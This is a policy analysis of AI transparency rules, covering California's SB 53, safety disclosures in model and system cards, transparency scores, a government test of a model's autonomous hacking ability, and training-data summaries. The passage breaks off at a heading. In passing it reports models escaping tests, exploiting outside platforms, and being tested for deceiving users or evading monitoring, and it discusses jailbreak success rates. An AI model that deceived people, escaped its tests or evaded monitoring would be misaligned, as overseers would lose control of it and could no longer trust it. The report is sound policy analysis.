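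The committee's amendments of July 2025 would have required large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they were following their own safety protocols. The audits would not have begun until 2030 because few firms were ready to do them. The Legislature dropped the requirement before it passed the bill in September. The final text requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with each model, so a developer that used none could comply by reporting that.

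Several other disclosures also became weaker between July and September:

- **Decisions to release.** The July draft required a developer to publish its reasoning if it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The final Act has no such requirement.
- **Outside testers.** The draft required details of when testers had access to a model, whether they were independent and what limits the company placed on them. The Act asks only about the extent of their involvement.
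- **Internal use.** Developers would have published their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. Now they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from public records requests.
- **Stolen weights.** Any unauthorised access to a model's weights would have counted as a critical safety incident. Under the Act it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

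The last change could matter a great deal for misuse. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, but SB 53 does not require a report of the theft until someone is hurt. A September analysis from the California Assembly describes a general decision to include certain categories of incident only when they cause actual harm.

A smaller change in wording also removed much human misuse from the Act. The July draft counted the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The final definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same limit applies to crimes such as theft and extortion. If a person picks the targets and directs the attack while the model does most of the technical work, the attack may fall outside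 the definition no matter how much damage it does. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon still counts even if a person is in charge.

Even then, the Act covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Ordinary fraud and sexual deepfakes are well below that threshold. Help with a weapon also doesn't count if the model supplies information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

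Some changes made the bill stricter for companies. The July draft set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the final Act lowered that figure to 50. The Act also sets a fine, which the draft had left blank, and explicitly requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

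New York followed a similar course. In mid-2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the RAISE Act as requiring disclosures and banning the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban, brought the law close to SB 53, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

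### Whether disclosure should come first

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers don't yet know which safety rules would work. If they act early, they may lock in measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it. The state can then check their claims and use what it learns to write better rules.

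John Bailey makes a related argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that required a particular test for hacking ability in 2025 might have been obsolete a year later, while a duty to publish results could still apply as the tests changed.

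The objection is that disclosure can replace the duties it is meant to prepare for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. According to SB 53, the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Under the law, a company writes its own framework and can later weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can punish the company for violating its framework but can't require a better one.

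Europe had an earlier version of this dispute. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly required ordinary chatbots to tell people they were dealing with a machine. After ChatGPT appeared, critics argued that this was not enough for large language models. A notice gives no information about the training data or the model's weaknesses, and it does not stop a user who wants to cause harm. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for lawmakers to deal with each one separately.

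The final EU law kept the notice and added duties for the developers of the underlying models. Article 55 requires some disclosure, but it also requires providers to test the most powerful models, reduce their systemic risks and protect them against theft. The EU therefore did not rely on disclosure alone, though it leaves providers considerable freedom in how they reduce the risks.

Defenders of SB 53 reasonably answer that it lets the state enforce companies' promises. Brookings calls it an attempt to convert years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. A company that once could have abandoned its safety framework without legal consequences can now be fined for not following it. But enforcement matters only if the promises are worth keeping and later laws fill the gaps.

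California has moved towards filling them. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. He also issued an executive order that, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are proposals, not law. They include safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

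This sequence fits the argument for starting with disclosure, but it is weak evidence that SB 53's reports prompted the new urgency. The governor's office attributes that urgency to dozens of incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also mentions apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons. Escapes like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would not necessarily count as critical safety incidents under SB 53, because the loss-of-control category requires death or injury. The state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. Officials may have learned something from confidential reports before then, but the public can't tell how much.

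### What a compute threshold covers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the amount of computing power, or compute, that went into training as a measure of how advanced a model is. The unit is a single arithmetical operation, such as one multiplication. Researchers often estimate the total for a model's initial training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens in its training. If a developer trains a model with 400 billion such weights on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25, just under SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

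But the statutory total includes both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. If it and other later training took another 10^25 operations, the invented model would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and become a frontier model under the Act. The next version's total would include all of those operations if the developer built it from the same weights.

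In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than the statutory threshold of 10^26 operations. These included some models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. If it had covered only initial training, those models might still have crossed the threshold.

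On that account, Anthropic counts training compute in much the same way as SB 53, and most of its 2026 models probably fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. The company itself may still be covered, because a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and the statement refers only to "most" models. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more compute.

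The Act's requirements for transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reports apply only to a frontier developer's frontier models. Anthropic could therefore be legally required to publish a report on one Claude model but not on another released a month later. The Act does encourage companies to report incidents involving smaller models. Its whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models, a category with no compute minimum.

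Developers sometimes use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, which can make the smaller model much more capable without a correspondingly large training run. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to produce those examples, so it is unclear whether that compute counts toward the law's threshold. A recital to the EU AI Act includes it in the total. The EU's threshold is also ten times lower, so a model that used 5 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold and well above the EU's.

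A fixed threshold for training operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose training a model to a certain level of hacking ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations in one year, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. It would take 10^26 operations a year later, and about 3.3 × 10^25 the year after that. The model would be just as useful to a misuser and just as dangerous to a victim, but its developer would no longer have the same legal duties.

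Bommasani and colleagues expected something like this. They called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised policymakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as adjust the cutoff. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition can be too broad, burdening fairly harmless models, or too narrow, missing dangerous ones.

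Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute works well on the first criterion because a company can plan its training run, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so an outsider could easily have put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

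Tests of what a model can do would measure the danger more directly than a compute threshold, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. California could combine the two approaches by keeping a compute threshold and adding any model that shows certain dangerous abilities. The Department can't make that change alone, because the final Act leaves any change in the definition of a covered developer to the Legislature. The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation.

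### Federal bills

As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted a general transparency law for frontier AI, though members have introduced several bills. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 would have required the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to set disclosure standards for training data and other matters, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It has not become law and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

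Much of the federal debate is about whether to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump returned to the issue with an executive order that December. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, he argued in the order that excessive state regulation would hold back innovation and leave companies facing 50 different sets of rules. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override them.

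SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. For now, state laws might set the standard for the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard. If they do, a user in Texas could read the same safety documents as a user in California.

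## Model cards, system cards and transparency scores

California's SB 53 lets a developer put its required transparency report in a model card or system card, which many companies were already publishing with their models. These documents describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests, where it fails and what safeguards it has.

### Who writes the cards and who reads them

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template had nine sections, including intended use, training data, test results and ethical concerns. They were mainly worried about models that work well on average but badly for some people, so they asked developers to report results separately for different groups. One of their sample cards, for software that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender. They paid less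 attention to misuse, though they asked developers to list uses that were out of scope.

A system card covers the model together with the protections around it, such as filters and account monitoring. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the cards have since grown into long technical reports. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the jailbreak tests begin on page 13 and the assessment of the most dangerous capabilities on page 71. Pages 20 to 70 are mostly about whether the model itself might deceive users, ignore restrictions or evade monitoring, which are mainly questions about malfunction.

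The developer's staff run most of the tests and write the card, which is usually published on the day the model is released. They sometimes include results from outside testers. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the safety lab Apollo Research both tested whether GPT-6 Astra behaved as OpenAI intended. Developers can also change a card after release. OpenAI (2026) added a note about updated tests to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, and a week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that run on the model. It recorded both changes in a public log, so readers can tell which version a journalist or regulator was using.

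Writing a card for a smaller model is much less work. On Hugging Face, a website where people share models, whoever uploads a model writes its card. The site's template has a section on out-of-scope use, which covers malicious use, but the uploader can leave it blank.

Customers read cards to choose a model, and researchers to see whether a model suits a study. Many other people learn the contents from summaries. The day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gave the main risk ratings in a one-minute article. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through the same card section by section for a newsletter, skipping the parts that looked as expected. Such summaries help a card reach more people, but they may leave out a detail that a security engineer needs.

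### The parts that bear on misuse

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Testers often switch off the safeguards first to learn what the model could do if those safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights. Regulators can use the results to decide which models need attention, and defenders can use them to see which attacks are becoming easier to carry out, but the results don't show how much help an ordinary user could get.

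For that, a reader needs the results of tests on the safeguards. OpenAI divided its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra into static ones, which use a fixed set of prompts, and multi-turn ones, in which the attempt continues over several messages. The difference matters because a determined user won't stop after one refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attempts and that each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 1 percent chance of getting through, but someone who tries 100 times has a chance of

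1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. If the company closes the account after five suspicious attempts, the chance is only about 5 percent. A card that gives the 99 percent figure without saying how monitoring works leaves out much of what determines the risk.

Developers also publish prohibited uses, either in the card or in a separate usage policy. A scammer can ignore a ban on fraud, but the ban gives the developer grounds to close the scammer's account. Business customers also learn from these rules what they must keep their own users from doing.

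Known weaknesses are the most practical part of a model or system card for anyone trying to repair a safeguard. Some weaknesses let harmful requests through, while others block legitimate ones because a safeguard is too strict. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its protections might mistake legitimate work for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, the user might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through another company's software would stop. A hospital planning to use the model to check its own network would want to know about these interruptions in advance.

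### How well developers fill in the cards

The largest early study of model cards found that developers often left out the sections most relevant to safety. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), by Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues, examined the cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. About 74 percent of the cards had some text on training, but only about 17 percent had any on limitations and about 15 percent had any on evaluation. Fewer than half the models on the site had a card, although those that did accounted for about 90 percent of downloads.

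Liang and colleagues then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding the cards was associated with a moderate rise in weekly downloads, which is some evidence that people read cards, or at least trust a model more when it has one. The study didn't measure what people did with the models after downloading them, so it provides no evidence that cards reduce misuse.

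The snapshot predates ChatGPT, and most of the models were far less capable than a modern chatbot. For a later and larger study, the *AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Pooja Rao and colleagues extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from nearly 460,000 Hugging Face cards. They compared these with a list of risks from academic research and a database of real incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias. Fraud and manipulation were common in the incident database, but both developers and academic researchers gave them little space, so the cards give a distorted picture of how people abuse models.

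Frontier developers write far more about misuse. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reviewed how three of them reported tests of their models' chemical and biological knowledge. They chose reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each report against STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests that includes, for example, how the test relates to a real threat, how the developer graded the answers and how human experts did on the same questions.

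Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact test conditions, which can determine the result. A model that answers once without tools may fail a question that it would get right with a search engine and ten attempts, so a low score could mean that the model is safe or that the testing was not thorough enough. Reed and colleagues suggested that developers adopt one another's best practices. Because they had picked three of the better reports, their findings probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

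### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose. A foundation model is a large model that companies can adapt to many purposes, such as the one behind a chatbot. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT started the index in 2023, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they produced the latest edition:

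1. They defined 100 indicators. Each one names a piece of information, explains what a company must disclose to satisfy it and gives an example.
2. They contacted 23 companies and eventually scored 13.
3. They asked the companies for reports on their own practices. Seven of the 13 supplied one. For the other six the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.
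4. They gave a point for each indicator that a company satisfied, for a total out of 100.
5. They discussed the scores with the companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more.

The indicators count equally and fall into three domains. Upstream indicators cover the resources that go into a model. There were 34 of these in 2025, including 12 on how the company acquired its training data and nine on computing power. Model indicators cover the model's properties, abilities, risks and release. Downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, under what policies and with what effects.

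Companies scored about 41 on average in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both let anyone download their models' weights.

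Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest and took the top three places. Wan and colleagues don't establish why, but a bank buying a model can ask for documents before it signs a contract, unlike a person using a free chatbot. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

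The index also supports Reed and colleagues' findings about safety tests. Companies often reported results but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers.

### Comparing scores across years

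The latest edition of the index is from December 2025. The mean score has risen and then fallen since the index began, but the method has changed with each edition.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Indicators | Mean | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
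| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 happened because the researchers asked companies to submit reports. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. The gain in transparency was real, but it may have come more from the researchers' requests than from any change in companies' attitudes. In 2025, 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent.

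The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose points. They added new subjects, including the use of AI-generated training data.

The 17-point fall also reflects a change in which companies were scored. Among the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average published score fell by only about 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers scored between 14 and 32, which pulled the overall mean down. BigCode, an open research project that had the top score of 85 in 2024, was not in the 2025 edition.

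Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, large drops even allowing for stricter indicators. However, Mistral prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so part of its drop may reflect less effort to help the researchers.

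### Transparency scores and misuse

Only a small part of the index concerns misuse. In the original list, two indicators covered whether the company reported tests for intentional harm and whether outsiders could reproduce them. Five more covered usage policies, including which uses the company prohibited and how it enforced the ban. A company could have disclosed nothing on these seven indicators and still scored as high as 93 out of 100. Other indicators, such as those on safeguards and outside testing, applied to both misuse and malfunction.

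The 2025 revision added indicators on how companies monitor the use of their models. Another indicator covers "bug bounties" for AI, which pay outsiders to find and report flaws. OpenAI met that indicator and Anthropic did not, although Anthropic had the higher total score. Someone interested mainly in jailbreaks might reasonably care more about that point than about the nine for computing power.

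No published study appears to have linked a higher score to less misuse, and such a link would be hard to establish. A researcher would need to know how often people misuse each company's models, but companies that look harder for misuse will find more of it. The companies also have very different users. IBM sells mainly to businesses, while anyone can open a ChatGPT account, so IBM would probably see fewer romance scammers than OpenAI regardless of either company's score.

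A single case can't settle whether transparency reduces misuse. In January 2026, regulators in several countries opened investigations after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. A month earlier, xAI had tied for the lowest transparency score. Grok could edit photographs on a large social network with weak restrictions, which explains the abuse more directly than xAI's failure to disclose information about its training data. At most, the same lack of care might lead to both poor disclosure and poor safeguards.

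The total score is too broad to show whether a particular disclosure, such as jailbreak test results, led to a particular change, such as a stronger filter. A better study would follow the same companies over time and look for such links.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability

In a recent case, a developer and a government body both disclosed a dangerous ability of a model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, with sections on its cyber tests, the threats it had considered and its safeguards. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level defined in its safety framework.

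Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, OpenAI explained that a model can meet that definition in two ways. It might find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Or it might plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states the finding more simply for a wider audience, saying that with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit new flaws "without a person guiding each step".

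On 1 December, AISI published its own results from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong security and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median time was 42.6 hours and its median cost was $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

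If the model's true success rate on this network were 78 percent and the runs were independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be 0.78^12, or about 5 percent. The true rate is therefore probably above 78 percent, though this conclusion applies only to this network.

The test was also easier than a real attack because AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A set-up error gave the model a head start too, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which concludes that the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. The result is still striking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

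The two disclosures are useful to different people. A company thinking of giving the model access to its systems could use OpenAI's card to ask about safeguards. A network's defenders could use AISI's time and cost figures to judge how cheap an attack could become if an attacker got past the safeguards or obtained a similar model without them. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, but the results weren't available until two weeks after launch, too late for a customer deciding on launch day.

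OpenAI could also act, and had already begun to while preparing GPT-6 Astra. It said that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first, and that it would later widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. These limits were a response to OpenAI's own tests, so AISI's December report cannot have caused them.

The clearest response to AISI's results came from the NCSC, which published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day they were released. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their networks to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The agency had helped to review the test network, so it was well placed to understand the result, and AISI's public report gave it evidence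 to show to everyone else.

Whether misuse becomes harder depends on whether the organisations that received the advice follow it, and four days after publication there were no figures on how many had. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes the NCSC's earlier report of a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI services. Changes to OpenAI's own safeguards don't affect an attacker running an open model. Faster repairs would help whichever model an attacker used, because none of the weaknesses exploited in those attacks was new. But the NCSC had given similar advice many times before, and attackers were still finding organisations that had not followed it.

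## Disclosure of training data

California and the European Union require developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Both rules mainly aim to inform consumers and to protect copyright and privacy. But training data can also affect misuse, because a model's ability to produce abusive images or explain how to make a weapon depends partly on what it learned from.

### What developers must publish

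California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve topics that developers must cover. They must give the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and state the number (a general range is enough) and types of data points. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any datasets, and whether the data include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of customers. The other topics are how and why the developer cleaned or changed the data, when it collected them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI.

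The law requires only "a high-level summary" and doesn't define how detailed the summary must be. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to industry objections. An earlier version of the bill required "a description" of the data. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, legislators weakened the wording and let developers give ranges instead of exact numbers.

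The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the EU's standard form for disclosing training data, which requires more detail about some sources than others. A developer must name every large public dataset, meaning one that supplied more than 3 percent of its public data of a given type, such as text or images. Developers that run crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy their contents, must list the top 10 percent of the domain names they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. For licensed data, developers need only disclose that they have deals with rights holders and what types of content these cover, because the rights holders already know about them.

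Open Future, a European think tank whose proposals influenced the form, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted broad size ranges instead of precise figures.

The table below compares both lists of requirements with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company wrote to comply with the EU rule.

| Subject | AB 2013 | EU template | OpenAI's entry |
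|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of data points, as a range if preferred | One of three ranges for each type of content | The top range for text, images, audio and video; for text, more than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Sources or owners | Names of the large ones | Common Crawl, and a general description of the rest |
| Crawled websites | Sources or owners | Top 10% of domain names | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but no names |
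| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Yes or no, and the types of content | "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Data about people | Whether there is personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the data came from users, and through which products | Conversations in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |
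| Illegal content | No separate topic, though cleaning is one of the twelve | General description of how the developer removed it | Measures that "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and other filters |

### What a reader can learn from OpenAI's summary

Some of this information is useful. ChatGPT customers learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations and can opt out. Website owners learn the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and can instruct it not to crawl their sites. But neither group can find out whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on a particular conversation or page.

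The list of public datasets is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but it names only Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which it lists as a source of text. If no public image dataset exceeded the 3 percent threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets at 3 percent each make only 99 percent. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI used that many or its list is incomplete. OpenAI also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and doesn't explain who collected the earliest part.

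Researchers at Mozilla and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin have developed a way to grade these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, defined 242 checks, such as whether a developer had filled in a given field clearly. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted it by importance and averaged the results into two grades. The transparency grade covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand it. The graders could not inspect the training data, so a good grade does not prove that a summary is true.

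In January 2026, researchers found no training data summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other developers. The document for Apertus, an open Swiss model family, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 percent for transparency and 25 percent for usefulness. Asked about its use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

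Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days earlier. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August. Its later list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80, and another 46 models appear to lack one. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines persuaded companies to publish, but the summaries are still poor. The one for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled.

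### Matching the disclosure to the goal

A better-written summary would still be too general for some purposes. Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels of data disclosure:

- **Dataset information** describes the data, including their size, sources and processing.
- **Supply-chain information** covers how the developer obtained the data, under what licences, and who collected or labelled them.
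- **A membership query** lets someone submit a document, such as a web page or book, and learn whether the training data included it.
- **Sample access** lets an outsider examine part of the data.
- **Full access** lets an outsider examine all of it.

AB 2013 and the EU template require only some of the information in the first two levels. Shen and colleagues worked out the minimum disclosure that each of several goals needs and found that many need more than the law requires, a mismatch they call a specification gap.

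| Goal | Minimum disclosure |
|---|---|
| Choose a product not trained on personal data | Dataset information |
| Learn whether a model's data include your name or likeness | Membership query |
| Check that a developer complied with licences | Supply-chain information |
| Protect the copyright in a particular work | Membership query |
| Check that the data represent the population fairly | Sample or full access |
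| Check whether particular test questions were in the training data | Membership query |
| Avoid products that depend on forced or child labour | Supply-chain information about data workers |

Suppose a woman who kept a blog about her family wants to know whether Google trained a chatbot on it. In its AB 2013 statement, which covers all its generative AI services, Google acknowledges that some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". That would be true whether or not Google had copied her blog, so it doesn't answer her question. A list of domain names would help only if her site were among the largest sources, which is unlikely for a family blog. She needs a way to ask whether her blog was in the training data, known as a membership query, and neither law requires companies to provide one. The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders,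 on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

A blogger who wants to know whether a model was trained on her posts cannot reliably find out by questioning the chatbot. A model can memorise a passage and still not repeat it when asked. Researchers have also found that language models can complete a passage word for word even when it was not in their training data. If the company offered to search the data for her and answered honestly, it would still need a rule for what counts as a match, since other people may have quoted, paraphrased or translated her posts. If it told her that her blog was not in the data, she could not check this without access to the data.

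### How training data could affect misuse

Shen and colleagues do not include reducing misuse among the goals they map. Their main categories are personal information, data quality, copyright and terms of use, valid tests, and the protection of data workers. An appendix adds environmental impact, competition, and the data that models generate while answering questions. They come closest to misuse when discussing data quality, where they mention that people may want better data to prevent dangerous answers. But they point out that developers can also correct for flawed data during training, so the data alone don't determine how a model behaves.

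The European Commission likewise lists copyright, privacy, non-discrimination, research and competition as reasons for its template. It addresses misuse only indirectly, in the section on illegal content, which is meant to reduce the risk that a model reproduces such content on a large scale.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports AB 2013, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds that the public can't tell whether developers have removed this data without data transparency.

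Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this argument. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models on data from which they had filtered out documents about biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and left their other capabilities about the same. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, which matters for open-weight models because users can easily undo trained refusals. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a user with a search tool could get around the safeguard.

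The second half of the argument depends on more disclosure than current law requires. A developer could satisfy AB 2013's data-cleaning requirement by stating that it had filtered the data for safety. The EU's section on illegal content doesn't help much either, because most biology papers that a weapon-maker might find useful are legal. To check the developer's claim, an auditor would need to search the data for the material the developer said it had removed.

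Data disclosure could also make safety tests easier to interpret, because a membership query could show whether a developer had trained its model on the questions in a well-known jailbreak test. However, disclosure seems unlikely to help with ordinary fraud, because a model learns to write a convincing advertisement from millions of harmless examples, and no developer could remove them all without making the model useless for honest work.

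### LAION-5B

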